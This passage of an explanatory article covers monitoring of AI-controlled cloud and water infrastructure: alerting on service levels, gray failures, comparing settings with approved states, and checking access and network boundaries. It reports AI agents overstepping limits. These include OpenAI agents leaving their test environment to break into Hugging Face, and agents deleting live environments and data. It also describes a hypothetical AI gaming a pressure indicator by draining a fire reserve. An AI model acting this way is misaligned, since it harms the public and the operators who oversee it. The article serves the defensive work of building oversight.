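# Monitoring AI-Controlled Infrastructure: Detecting Escalation, Spread Between Sites and Loss of Control

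## What AI-controlled infrastructure is and what can go wrong in it

AI-controlled infrastructure is a technical service or physical plant whose operating state an AI system can change, with or without prior human approval. The operating state includes anything staff could otherwise change by hand, such as the speed of a pump, the dose of chlorine in drinking water or the number of servers behind a website. The AI may be a simple statistical model, trained on past measurements, that calculates one number, such as how far to open a valve. More complex systems, called agents, are programs built on large language models. They read alerts and logs, form a hypothesis about a fault and choose a command to fix it.

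Monitoring such a system means collecting its telemetry (the measurements and logs it sends out), recognising when something has gone wrong, and alerting someone who can still act on it. Ordinary automation also needs monitoring, since even a float switch that starts a pump when a tank runs low can flood a building. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* why AI makes the task harder. A controller needs some complexity to cope with many different situations, but the more complex it is, the less well people can reason about what it will do in a situation it cannot handle.

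### Three degrees of authority

An AI system may advise, leaving a person to read the recommendation and do the work. It may prepare an action and carry it out once a person approves. Or it may act alone, and people learn of the action from a report or from its effects. An AI that only advises falls outside the definition above, because it changes nothing itself, but it can easily be given direct control. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* reports that two years later the AI was controlling the cooling directly. It took in readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, according to VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018). Software in the cloud checked each action against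 a set of safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system checked it again. Staff could also leave AI control at any time, and fixed on-site rules would then take over, as 9to5Google reported.

Microsoft offers the three degrees as settings in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services and repairs some of them. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. In ReadOnly mode the agent never acts, in Review mode it proposes an action for a person to approve or deny, and in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* presents the sequence as a way to extend trust in stages.

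An agent's mode only partly determines how much authority it has. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the approval step in Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send an email, post to a team's chat or query an outside data source without asking, unless the customer adds further rules. A separate setting determines which resources the agent can reach. A new agent starts in Review by default, but an incident response plan, which governs how the agent handles incoming incidents, starts in Autonomous, even though Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production. A customer who accepts every default and grants the permissions would therefore have an agent that repairs live services without asking, even though its general setting is Review.

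An agent's advice can also turn into action when a second agent carries it out. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a comparable product, the DevOps Agent. According to AWS, it starts investigating as soon as an alert triggers, finds a probable cause, and writes a plan with steps to fix the fault, check the result and undo the change if necessary. This plan is only advice, but AWS says the agent also writes instructions that a second agent can implement, for instance as improvements to code. If nobody reads the instructions before they are implemented, the two agents together act alone, even if the first is labelled as advisory. An operator therefore has to establish how much authority the whole arrangement has for each kind of action.

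### What is running in late 2026

Microsoft uses the SRE Agent on its own services. When it opened the product to all customers in March 2026, it reported more than 1,300 agents in use inside the company and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. By August, Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reported that the agent was used across more than 3,000 internal services and had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" of them resolved without human intervention. The two incident counts are not directly comparable, because the agent may have only investigated some of the incidents it processed. "Up to 50%" is also a maximum, not an average, and all of these figures come from Microsoft, which sells the product. Still, if only 1% of the incidents processed were resolved without human intervention, that would be more than 15,000 incidents.

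The agent can execute any command in Azure's command-line tool, on any type of resource, within its permissions. The same symptom may lead it to restart a service in one case and add capacity in another. Microsoft expanded the agent's capabilities again at its Ignite conference in November 2026. Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of product announcements, describes how the agent gets its own identity in the company's access system, works alongside other teams' agents and, in a preview, connects to customers' AWS and Google Cloud accounts. Connections to Google Cloud start with read access only. The same announcements introduced a more cautious variant for one of Microsoft's hosting services. This variant asks before it reads anything, and it only proposes fixes and never changes a resource.

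The fullest public description of an AI-controlled physical plant comes from South Korea. K-water, a public water corporation, had converted 43 regional treatment plants to AI operation by the end of 2025, according to a May 2026 report in the Korean newspaper Asia Today, *사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다*. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how the plants work. Every one to five minutes, the software analyses live measurements with models trained on one to three years of plant data, then sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight processes, from the intake to ozone treatment. For chemical dosing, it sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the dose from temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity, and injects it. According to Shin, staff who relied on laboratory tests and reference tables needed more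 than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. The software responds within minutes, so it could also deliver a wrong dose that quickly.

Shin calls this autonomous operation and claims "zero human error" for it, but the Korean press is more reserved. Asia Today places the plants at Level 1 of K-water's three levels, initial autonomy, with staff working alongside the AI. It gives both Level 2 and full autonomy as aims for 2030, though they cannot both be the next step. Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진*, from later the same month, says the AI functions currently assist people. The degree of autonomy probably varies by function. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the AI switches pumps on and off, while the energy system "suggests" operating plans and the maintenance system only raises alarms. One plant could have all three degrees of autonomy, and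 a monitor designed for one of them would not suit the others.

K-water's models and Microsoft's agent also differ in how wrong a single output can be. A dosing model can return a wrong number, which a simple range check may catch, whereas an agent with access to every command can take the wrong kind of action altogether.

### The control loop and the path of an alarm

Both cases use a control loop. A sensor measures the process, say the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with the level the operator wants and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a pump motor or a valve, applies the correction, the process responds, and the sensor measures the result. At K-water, sensors send readings to the plant's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software through which operators see and command field equipment. The AI calculates control values,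 and pumps start or stop. Engineers call all computers that sense or control physical equipment operational technology (OT). In a cloud service, telemetry takes the place of the sensor, the agent is the controller, a management command is the actuator, and the running service is the process. Hochstein likewise describes an on-call AI agent as a form of control-system automation.

A control loop can correct only what it measures. If a tank's level sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller will keep filling the tank after it is full, even though every other part of the loop is working as designed.

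Alarms use the same telemetry but send it to people. Software compares a measurement with a limit or a model's prediction and raises an alarm on a screen or pager. A person has to notice the alarm, work out what it means, decide what to do, and then correct the setting or switch the AI off. Further readings must confirm that the intervention worked. Despite its name, the detection-to-containment time runs from the start of the unsafe behaviour, before anyone has detected it, to the confirmation that its effects are bounded.

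Each step can fail, and some alarms depend on the calculations they should check. For example, K-water's energy system raises an alarm when forecast power demand exceeds a target peak, so the alarm may not go off if the forecast is too low.

Agents change the path more deeply, because the alarm may reach the AI before it reaches a person. In Microsoft's Autonomous mode, people find out when the agent reports that it has restarted the service. Hochstein discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, for AI agents to respond first to every alert, with a tool for paging a human when they cannot find a solution. The AI that controls the system would then also decide whether to alert a person.

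### A water company with three sites

An invented water company illustrates these relations. It has three sites, each with its own pumps and storage tank. Every five minutes, an AI reads the tank level and pressure at each site, takes the expected consumption from a demand forecast, and sets the pump speeds. All three sites use the same forecast. Operators in a small control room watch the sites and can take over the pumps by hand.

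The AI acts alone because it chooses settings too often for a person to consider each one carefully. If each of three sites gets a new setting every five minutes, that makes 36 settings an hour, or 864 a day. A person approving all of them would have to make a decision every 100 seconds, day and night. The company could ask for approval only when a setting differs greatly from the previous one, but it would then have to trust the rule that picks out the unusual ones.

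A site here means a part of the infrastructure that is meant to fail separately from the others. The company's three sites have separate pumps and tanks, so a burst pipe at one leaves the other two running. But all three depend on the same demand forecast. If it predicts half the real demand for Monday morning, the AI will run the pumps too slowly at all three sites at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that the operator had counted as independent. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, argue that shared models, data and software can create routes for failure that a map of physical connections does not show.

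### Six failures that monitoring must catch

| Failure | Definition | Example at the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded service | Users receive less than the service should deliver, or receive it late or in poorer quality | Pressure drops on the upper floors during the morning peak |
| Boundary failure | An AI system reaches data, equipment or networks outside those assigned to it | The AI, which has charge of the pumps only, sends a command to the chlorine doser |
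| Unauthorized change | A change to the system's state that no valid approval covers | The maximum pump speed rises, and no engineer has signed for it |
| Dependency failure | The loss or corruption of something the system relies on, such as a name server, a forecast or the AI model itself | The forecast still shows Sunday's demand on Monday morning |
| Unsafe escalation | Successive automated actions that enlarge a disturbance or widen the scope of intervention instead of ending it | A main bursts, the AI takes the low pressure for high demand, and each increase in pump speed drives more water out of the break |
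| Loss of control | The people responsible can no longer determine what the system does, or cannot do so before serious harm | The control room switches to manual, and the pumps go on following the AI's settings |

Boundary failures and unauthorized changes are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the other. If an AI that controls water pumps reads customers' billing records, it crosses a boundary but changes nothing. If it alters the pumps' speed limit without approval, it makes an unauthorized change while staying on its own equipment. It can also cause harm without doing either, because a badly chosen pump speed can leave a hospital without water even when that speed is within every limit and covered by a standing approval.

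One kind of failure can also lead to another. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant that only advises. An attacker corrupts a document the assistant draws on, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like correct procedure, and an operator who is short of time accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays containment. The dependency failure has led to a change to the grid with a human approval on record, but that record is evidence only that someone agreed to the change.

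Hochstein describes how escalation could lead to loss of control. AI agents meet an incident too complex for them and, instead of calling for help, attempt repairs that make it worse. People join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still attempting repairs. This is a prediction, and he cites no case of it in operations work. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, also warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

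### Five views and four questions

Engineers and researchers disagree about where protection should come from. Some would have operators monitor the service that users receive, because any failure that matters will show up there, whatever its cause. Others would monitor every change and every boundary to catch faults before users notice them. A third group would have operators check continually whether staff can still understand the system and take it over. Safety engineers have long favoured a separate protective system, with its own sensors and its own means of stopping the plant, that works regardless of what the main controller does. A fifth approach, which Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment, restricts the AI's permissions and connections so that an undetected failure can do only limited damage.

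These views differ on four questions, all of which the water company faces. The first is whether there is enough time between detection and harm, since a pressure alarm is of little use if the tank empties before anyone can reach the controls. The second is whether monitoring at one site can catch a failure that spreads to others, because each site's readings may look tolerable while the same forecast error drains all three tanks. The third is whether the monitoring fails together with the system it monitors. An alarm that uses the faulty forecast as its baseline for normal demand will not go off. The fourth is how to show that the monitoring is sufficient. A year without alarms does not show this, because the company would get the same record if its monitors missed every fault.

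## The case for watching the service its users receive

Site reliability engineers tend to start from the user when they decide what to monitor. Ewaschuk wrote *My Philosophy on Alerting* after seven years on call, many of them at Google. It argues that an alarm that wakes someone up should measure a symptom, meaning something users notice, rather than a cause. For example, users care whether their queries fail, not whether a database server is down.

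Google Cloud claims that a system has more possible causes of trouble than chess has possible moves, so nobody can write an alarm for each. Ewaschuk, by contrast, lists only four things that users care about: the service works correctly, it is fast, their data is safe and up to date, and all the features function. An operator has to measure these symptoms anyway, because any list of causes will be incomplete. An alarm on a cause then mostly duplicates the symptom alarm, and it may also go off when nothing is wrong, for instance when staff shut down one server on purpose and others take over its work. Ewaschuk could respond with urgency only a few times a day, and Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* warns that people who get too many alarms start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones.

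AI control strengthens this argument. If an agent can run any command in a cloud platform, the possible causes of a failure include every sequence of commands it might choose. Counting failed requests works for all of them and doesn't require understanding the agent's reasoning. At the invented water company, pressure at the customer's tap drops whether a pump has broken, the forecast is wrong or the AI has mistaken a burst main for high demand.

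### From a measurement to an alarm

A service level indicator is the share of events that went well, such as the share of requests that a website answered without an error. A service level objective is the target for that share over a set period. The error budget is the number of bad events the target allows. Over 30 days (43,200 minutes), an objective of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure, or 86.4 minutes in which half of all requests fail.

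Google's *Alerting on SLOs* shows that the obvious alarm, which goes off whenever more than 0.1% of recent requests fail, works badly. Ten minutes at that error rate use up only 0.02% of the monthly error budget, so a team could receive 144 such alarms every day, ignore them all and still meet its objective. Averaging over 36 hours removes most of these alarms, but after a total outage the average stays above the limit for a day and a half, so the alarm continues long after the repair.

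Google's solution uses the burn rate, which is the actual error rate divided by the permitted one. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. Google suggests paging an engineer when the burn rate over the past hour exceeds 14.4. An hour is 1/720 of 30 days, so an hour at that rate spends 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget, and the whole budget would be gone in 50 hours. For slower losses, Google suggests a page if the service spends 5% of the budget in six hours, and a ticket for the next working day if it spends 10% in three days.

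Each of these alarms combines a long window, which shows that the loss is large enough to matter, with a short one, which shows that it is still going on. Google pairs one hour with five minutes, and the alarm goes off only if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 in both. A total outage triggers it after about 52 seconds. Once someone has repaired the fault, the hourly average can stay high for most of an hour, but the five-minute average soon falls and the alarm stops. Without the short window, a second failure in that hour could go unnoticed because the alarm would already be sounding.

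The water company can use the same method with pressure readings instead of requests. Suppose it installs pressure loggers at 20 points in its network, including some top floors, and each takes a reading every minute. A reading is good if the pressure is at or above the minimum the company promises. The loggers produce 864,000 readings in 30 days, of which 864 are allowed to be low. In any hour they produce 1,200 readings, and a burn rate of 14.4 corresponds to just over 17 low ones. If pressure fails everywhere, all 20 loggers record low readings in the first minute and the alarm goes off at once. If only one top floor loses pressure, the alarm takes 18 minutes, and the AI will have set the pump speeds three or four times by then.

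### Probes and comparisons

Some services have too few users for this arithmetic. In Google's example of a service with ten requests an hour, a single failed request uses up 13.9% of the monthly budget. Operators can add end-to-end probes, which send artificial requests along the same path as a real user's and check the responses. For the water company, a probe could be a test tap at the far end of a street, opening every few minutes to measure pressure, flow and chlorine. It would work even at night, when few people use water.

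Google acknowledges that probes have weaknesses. They can imitate only a small portion of what users do. If a fault affects real users but not the probes, the probes' successful requests also dilute the failures, and the alarm may not go off. An operator can avoid this dilution by keeping separate indicators for probes and customers.

An indicator can also show whether the AI is helping, if the operator has a baseline for comparison. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) includes such a baseline in a test where AI agents controlled live copies of three online applications, including a shop and a train ticket service. The test software introduced about sixty faults over an hour, often several at a time, followed by half an hour of observation. The researchers counted the requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, then divided that number by the count from a run with the same schedule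 of faults but no agent. A result above 100% would mean that users were better off without the agent.

The researchers also scored how well each agent handled the faults. An agent earned a third of the credit for linking a fault to its alerts, a third for locating it, and a third for repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and agents often located faults but almost never finished a repair in that time. An agent could therefore look competent in its incident reports while users waited as long as they would have without it. *SREGym* (2026), a test of single incidents, likewise judges repairs by the actual state of the system and its applications. Tian and colleagues report that the best agents repaired up to 78.5% of the faults in *SREGym*. Their own test was deliberately harsher than a typical hour in production, so the low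 score does not predict how often an agent would fail in ordinary service.

Google has compared live incidents handled with and without AI assistance. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that engineers who received an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause took 10% less time on average to bring an incident under control. The AI only gave advice in that experiment, and the figure is Google's own.

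The water company could run one site on float switches and leave the other two to the AI. Sites differ in their hills and their customers, so the company would have to change which site uses the switches every few weeks to separate the AI's effect from those differences. The site on float switches also must not use the shared demand forecast, because the comparison could not then reveal a forecast error.

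### When the health checks pass and users suffer

All this depends on choosing a measurement that matches what users experience. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud in which the measurements did not match users' experience. In the paper's model, a system contains an observer, which monitors the system's health, and a reactor, which starts repairs. A gray failure occurs when at least one user finds the system unhealthy but the observer detects no problem. The reactor then does nothing. In the researchers' experience, gray failures are behind most cloud incidents.

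In one type of incident, virtual machines (computers simulated in software that customers rent) had severe network connection problems. The failure detector relied on heartbeats, short regular messages confirming that a machine is running. These kept arriving because they left the virtual machine through a local channel on the physical computer, which bypassed the faulty connection. Recovery began only when a customer complained. In another incident, a storage server was nearly full, but a bug in its capacity reports hid this from the software that assigned it data. The software kept sending more data, and the server repeatedly crashed and restarted. Eventually the system removed the server, which put more load on the others and started a cascade of failures.

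Ordinary automation ran these systems, but an AI controller that received the same false capacity reports could easily make the same decision, and it might try a wider range of repairs.

Even a probe can miss a gray failure if the probe is much simpler than users' requests. Suppose a data centre has four central network switches, and one of them silently drops some traffic. A probe between two servers passes through the faulty switch one time in four. A user's request may need answers from 20 servers, each by its own route. Huang and colleagues give the chance that such a request crosses a particular switch as 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m, where n is the number of switches and m the number of servers. Here that is 1 − (3/4)^20, or 99.7%. Almost every request is therefore at risk of delay, while at least three quarters of the probes detect no fault.

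Huang and colleagues also describe how these failures develop. At first the system suppresses a small fault, then some users notice it, and finally the service breaks down and the observer detects it too. A program that gradually uses up a computer's memory typically fails this way. An operator who relies on the observer loses the time when repair would have been easiest.

Gray failure is a stronger objection to internal health checks than to monitoring the service itself. Huang and colleagues propose remedies including probes that approximate the user's view, more varied measurements inside the virtual machines, and combining observations from many parts of the system. But they consider it infeasible for a shared cloud to measure everything its many applications experience. Seven years later, *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024) still presented case studies from Azure.

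Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE* that fixed objectives work reasonably well when people use a service in similar ways, but that it is hard to find one threshold that suits all the customers of a product like Google Cloud. An average can also hide an outage for a single important user, such as a hospital, which therefore needs its own indicator. If the water company expanded its network to 2,000 loggers, a hospital with one of them could be without water all month and account for only 0.05% of the readings, half the error budget.

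Missing measurements can also make a failing service appear healthy. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production system for running AI agents in which a summary counted only the checks that reported a failure. Checks that had crashed returned a different result and were left out of the count, so the audit printed "all invariants hold" even though many of its checks weren't working. An ordinary programming mistake caused this, not a decision by an AI. The water company would make the same mistake if it counted only low readings, because a logger with a flat battery sends no readings at all. The company should treat a missing reading as a bad one until someone has checked.

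### An AI that optimizes the indicator

So far the indicator has been wrong by accident. An AI instructed to keep it green may also find ways that don't improve the service or that make it more fragile. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts, waits for a set period after each repair and stops if the alert has cleared. Restarting a program that is using up memory would satisfy this rule, although the problem would return in a few hours. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report no harm from the rule, and Google also compares the agent's repairs with ones that human experts have verified. Without that second check, an operator would know only that the alert had cleared.

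The AI at the water company could do something similar with its tanks. Suppose its instructions are to use as little electricity as possible while keeping the pressure indicator at 100%. Customers at one site draw 300 cubic metres an hour, the AI pumps only 200, and the tank supplies the rest. If the tank held 600 cubic metres at the start, it will be empty after six hours. Until then the pressure hardly falls, and every logger records a good value. But the last 200 cubic metres are a reserve for fighting fires, and the AI starts using them after four hours. This does not break its instructions, because the indicator does not measure the reserve.

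There appears to be no documented case of an AI doing this to the indicator of a live service, and the nearest case involves people. Google's storage system Bigtable once had an objective based on the average speed that a well-behaved artificial client experienced. The slowest 5% of requests were often much slower than the rest and pulled the average down, which set off so many alarms that engineers missed problems affecting real users. The team temporarily relaxed the objective and based it on the 75th percentile, the time within which three quarters of requests finish, so delays in the slowest quarter no longer set off alarms. The team did this openly, to free time for repairs, and Google says the service improved faster as a result. Still, the case shows that changing an indicator can silence alarms before the service gets any better. An AI with permission to edit its own objective could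 do the same without any commitment to make repairs afterwards.

### Measuring margins as well

Defenders of the user's view have two replies. One is to take measurements outside the system, where the AI cannot influence them. Google's Detectr, itself an AI system, searches social media, support requests and forums for groups of similar complaints. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that engineers learned of many outages mainly through Detectr, and that it spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption. For the water company, telephone complaints about weak showers would serve the same purpose. But customers have to suffer before they complain, and they would not complain about the shrinking fire reserve.

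The other reply is to monitor margins. Google recommends measuring four things for any service: response time, traffic, errors and saturation (how full the service is). Ewaschuk accepts alarms for resources that are about to run out, and suggests one for when usage is above 80% and the remainder will last less than four hours. The water company could set an alarm for when the tank is due to reach the fire reserve within two hours. In the example, it would go off after two hours, with 400 cubic metres left. Staff would then have two hours before the AI started using the reserve and four before the tank was empty.

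This remedy is sensible, but it gives up part of the original principle, because a tank level is a cause that no customer notices. Google concedes that testing a service from outside is "fairly useless" for imminent problems. Davidovič and Beyer (2019), also at Google, argue in *Reduce toil through better alerting* that sorting alarms into good ones on symptoms and bad ones on causes makes extra work for the people who write them. Under this remedy, someone has to list the margins that matter, such as stored water, spare pumps and chlorine stocks. That list is much shorter than a list of every possible cause, but it can also be incomplete.

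Malesevic and Heiser describe using AI to detect unusual behaviour without a fixed threshold. This approach might reveal a margin that nobody had listed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues are more cautious about applying it to ordinary telemetry, because a new feature or a normal shift in traffic can look like a failure.

### Failures without a symptom in time

Some failures are too fast for any alarm of this kind. An objective of 99.999% allows 26 seconds of complete failure in 30 days, which is less time than many monitoring systems leave between measurements. In that case, Google advises designing the service so that a total outage is extremely unlikely, for example by trying each change on 1% of users first.

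Other faults cause no symptom until a second event occurs. If the backup pump at a site breaks, pressure stays normal until the main pump breaks as well. Ewaschuk therefore treats the loss of the last spare as an imminent problem and would page someone for it. He makes another exception for faults that do too little harm to show in the indicator. If a service has an objective of 99.99% and a known fault makes 0.001% of requests fail, the operator has to monitor that fault directly.

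Users may also be unable to notice the harm. Water that has lost its chlorine can look normal and arrive at full pressure, and people may fall ill only days later. Google gives private content that anyone can read as an example of a symptom, yet every page may load quickly and without an error. An operator can create indicators for such harms, by measuring chlorine or testing whether a stranger can open a private file, but only after thinking of them.

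Boundary failures and unauthorized changes are even harder for customers to see. If the AI that runs the pumps reads billing records, the water pressure does not change. If it raises the maximum pump speed without approval, customers may notice nothing for months, until the pumps run at the new speed and burst an old main. Loss of control can also stay hidden, because a manual switch that no longer works has no effect on the service until someone needs it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American standards institute NIST, treats consistency of service as only one of six subjects for monitoring, along with others such as security and compliance.

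## The case for watching changes and boundaries

Customers may not notice a boundary failure or an unauthorized change, but computers can record both, for example by logging which account opened which file. Security agencies and auditors rely on such records to make their case. An AI acts on a system through accounts, commands and network connections, and before any user is harmed, software can compare all of these with what the operator has approved. For example, a program can detect that a pump's speed limit is above the approved one without determining why the AI raised it.

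### Comparing the actual state with the approved one

Engineers call this comparison reconciliation. It begins with a known good state, a list of the settings, programs, accounts and network rules in place when engineers last confirmed that the system worked properly. For the water company, the list would include the maximum speed of every pump and the name of everyone who may log in. It should also include the version of the forecast model, because a supplier update could change how all three sites behave without altering any limits.

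The AI chooses 864 pump settings a day, so the list cannot contain one correct speed for each pump. The engineers instead write a standing approval with conditions that software can test. For example, the speed must stay between 600 and 1,450 revolutions per minute, it may rise by no more than 100 at a time, and the command must come from the AI's own account.

The AI needs its own account so that the log shows which actions it took. If it logs in as the engineer who installed it, the log records its commands under her name, and nobody can tell later whether she or the AI raised a limit. The same problem arises when several AIs share an account. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes an internal software service for which many of its research agents shared a single credential by design. An entry under that credential could not by itself show which agent had acted. OpenAI removed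 the credential from new research work in July, after agents had taken over the service.

The log should come from the gateway that passes commands to the pumps, since a faulty AI that wrote its own log could leave things out. Each entry gives the time, the account, the old and new values and the approval that covers the change. The gateway also adds a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous hash: h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1)). If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The company copies the latest hash every few minutes to a computer that the AI cannot reach, so it can detect the alteration by comparing the log's hashes with the copy.

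Even a perfect log omits any command that bypassed the gateway, so the comparison program reads the actual settings from the equipment. It takes the known good state, applies every change approved since then, and compares the result with the readings. If the approved limit for a pump is 1,450 and the pump's controller reports 1,600, the program looks for an approval and finds none. The log may contain a command from the AI's account, sent at 3:12 a.m., that raised the limit. If it contains no such command, the alarm should be more urgent, because either the log is incomplete or someone has found another way to control the pump.

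An approved change that never took effect also produces a difference. If engineers lowered a limit on Tuesday and the controller still has the old value on Wednesday, the pump lacks the protection staff believe it has, even though nobody has done anything forbidden.

False alarms limit how strict the program can be. If it checks 2,000 settings every hour, it makes 48,000 comparisons a day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, perhaps because the program read a value halfway through an approved change, staff get almost five false alarms a day, or 144 a month. With one real unauthorized change a month, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to work out this relation between false alarms and real events. If a second reading a minute later cleared 99% of the false differences, one or two false alarms a month would remain.

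An hourly comparison detects a lasting change half an hour after it happens, on average. By then, the AI has set each site's pumps about six more times. If the AI raises a limit and lowers it again between two comparisons, the change will appear only in the log.

The North American electricity grid has a binding rule of this kind. CIP-010, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires owners of the most critical control systems to keep a baseline of their software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorize every departure from that baseline and check for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days. The water company's AI would choose 30,240 pump settings in that time. This interval may suit software that people update a few times a year, but it is much too slow for checking an AI's commands.

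### Connections and access rights

Boundary monitoring applies the same idea to the network. The water company's AI needs four destinations: the control gateway at each of the three sites and the server that supplies the demand forecast. If it contacts each of them every five minutes, it makes 1,152 connections a day, all to addresses on a short list. A firewall can block connections to any other address, but an attempt should still raise an alarm because the AI had no reason to make it. The amount of data matters too. If the AI usually sends a few megabytes a day to the forecast server and one night sends two gigabytes, something is wrong even though the server is on the list.

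A short list is harder to write for an agent that does research on the web, because any public site may be relevant to its task. A connection to a site also looks the same in the log whether the agent reads a published table or gets into files behind it.

A monitor at the outer edge of a network also misses traffic between machines inside it. NERC's newer standard CIP-015 therefore requires grid owners to collect data on traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it. The American energy regulator FERC approved the standard in June 2025, and the first compliance deadlines fall in late 2028.

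Access rights need a separate comparison, because an account can have a dangerous permission for months before anyone uses it. Every night, the company can compare the actual permissions on each system with the approved list, looking for new administrators and accounts that have gained rights. Permissions the AI has never used are also worth reviewing. Staff can withdraw most of them without affecting its work, though it may need a few in emergencies.

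The security training organisation SANS gave similar advice after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in July 2026. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving each account as few rights as possible, using credentials that expire quickly, and watching for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". It describes these remedies as older than the threat. That supports the auditors' case, since operators can already buy most of the tools, but it leaves open why the remedies were not enough at companies that knew about them.

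### What the security agencies ask for

Most of these checks appear in the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 with agencies from five other countries. The agencies ask operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on one, and to log the components' inputs and outputs. Making this list may take some work, because some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to function. The agencies therefore advise operators to demand details of such features in their contracts with suppliers.

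Operators should also define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to repair the system or restore it from a backup. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, separate from ordinary users and machines. For the network, the agencies recommend recording which machines exchange data with the AI, who has access to it, and what data leaves, by device and identity.

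The agencies prefer designs in which the plant's network pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way in. This works well for their own monitoring example, an AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and can only read data. The water company's AI, however, has to send pump speeds back, so the company needs a return path, which it can restrict with a gateway that accepts only pump speeds. The agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control, along with safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person steps in. They do not explain how to reconcile thousands of automatic changes with an approved state.

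The guidance is voluntary and gives no data on how many failures the recommended checks catch. Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and other companies that sell network monitoring contributed to it. Their commercial interest does not make the advice wrong, but the agencies' endorsement is not proof that the checks work.

In May 2026, American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies followed with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the five allies' first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents, with 30 pages on their risks and how organisations should respond. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guidance is for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents, not only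 plant operators. This matters to a water company that rents an agent from a cloud provider, because each holds some of the records the other would need.

Lawyers also recommend such records for compliance. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) expects more compliance requirements for AI agents and advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". A record that satisfies an auditor may still be useless during an overnight incident unless software also compares it with the state of the plant and alerts someone.

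### Harm from an authorized account

All these checks compare what happened with what someone allowed, so they work badly when someone has allowed too much. In December 2025, for example, a 13-hour disruption at AWS affected one service in one mainland China region. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that access control was at fault, not the AI, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

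The newspaper reported that an AI controlled the change, while Amazon said that an AI tool was merely involved and that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. Both accounts can be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon's explanation does not show that an engineer would have made the same choice, nor does the newspaper's report show that agents make it more often than engineers do.

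If Amazon is right about the permissions, a nightly comparison of access rights with an approved list could have revealed that they were too broad before any human or AI used them. This is probably the best argument for monitoring access rights, because staff can remove a danger before it causes a symptom or even a change. But if a manager had approved the broad permissions, they would have been on the list and the comparison would have found nothing.

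Monitoring the change itself would have helped less. If permission to use a command counts as approval to use it, the software will never raise an alarm about an authorized account. If every deletion needs its own approval, an unapproved one sets off the alarm immediately, but the data is already gone. After a loss like the one at PocketOS, a software company whose live data an AI agent deleted, an alarm can only make the repair start sooner.

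The water company faces a subtler form of this problem. Suppose a standing approval lets the AI stop any pump to save energy, and at two in the morning it stops all the pumps at one site. The approval covers every command, but the site now has no supply apart from its tank. The company can add a condition that at least one pump must always run, but its engineers have to foresee that combination of commands. Monitoring changes therefore has the same weakness that site reliability engineers see in alarms on causes, because someone has to list in advance what could go wrong.

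### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

The two best-documented boundary failures of 2026 both involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing. Both incidents show how well boundary monitoring works when an AI acts in ways its operator did not intend. They were not failures of AI-controlled infrastructure, because nobody had put the agents in charge of the systems they reached.

In July, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. The following dates come from OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

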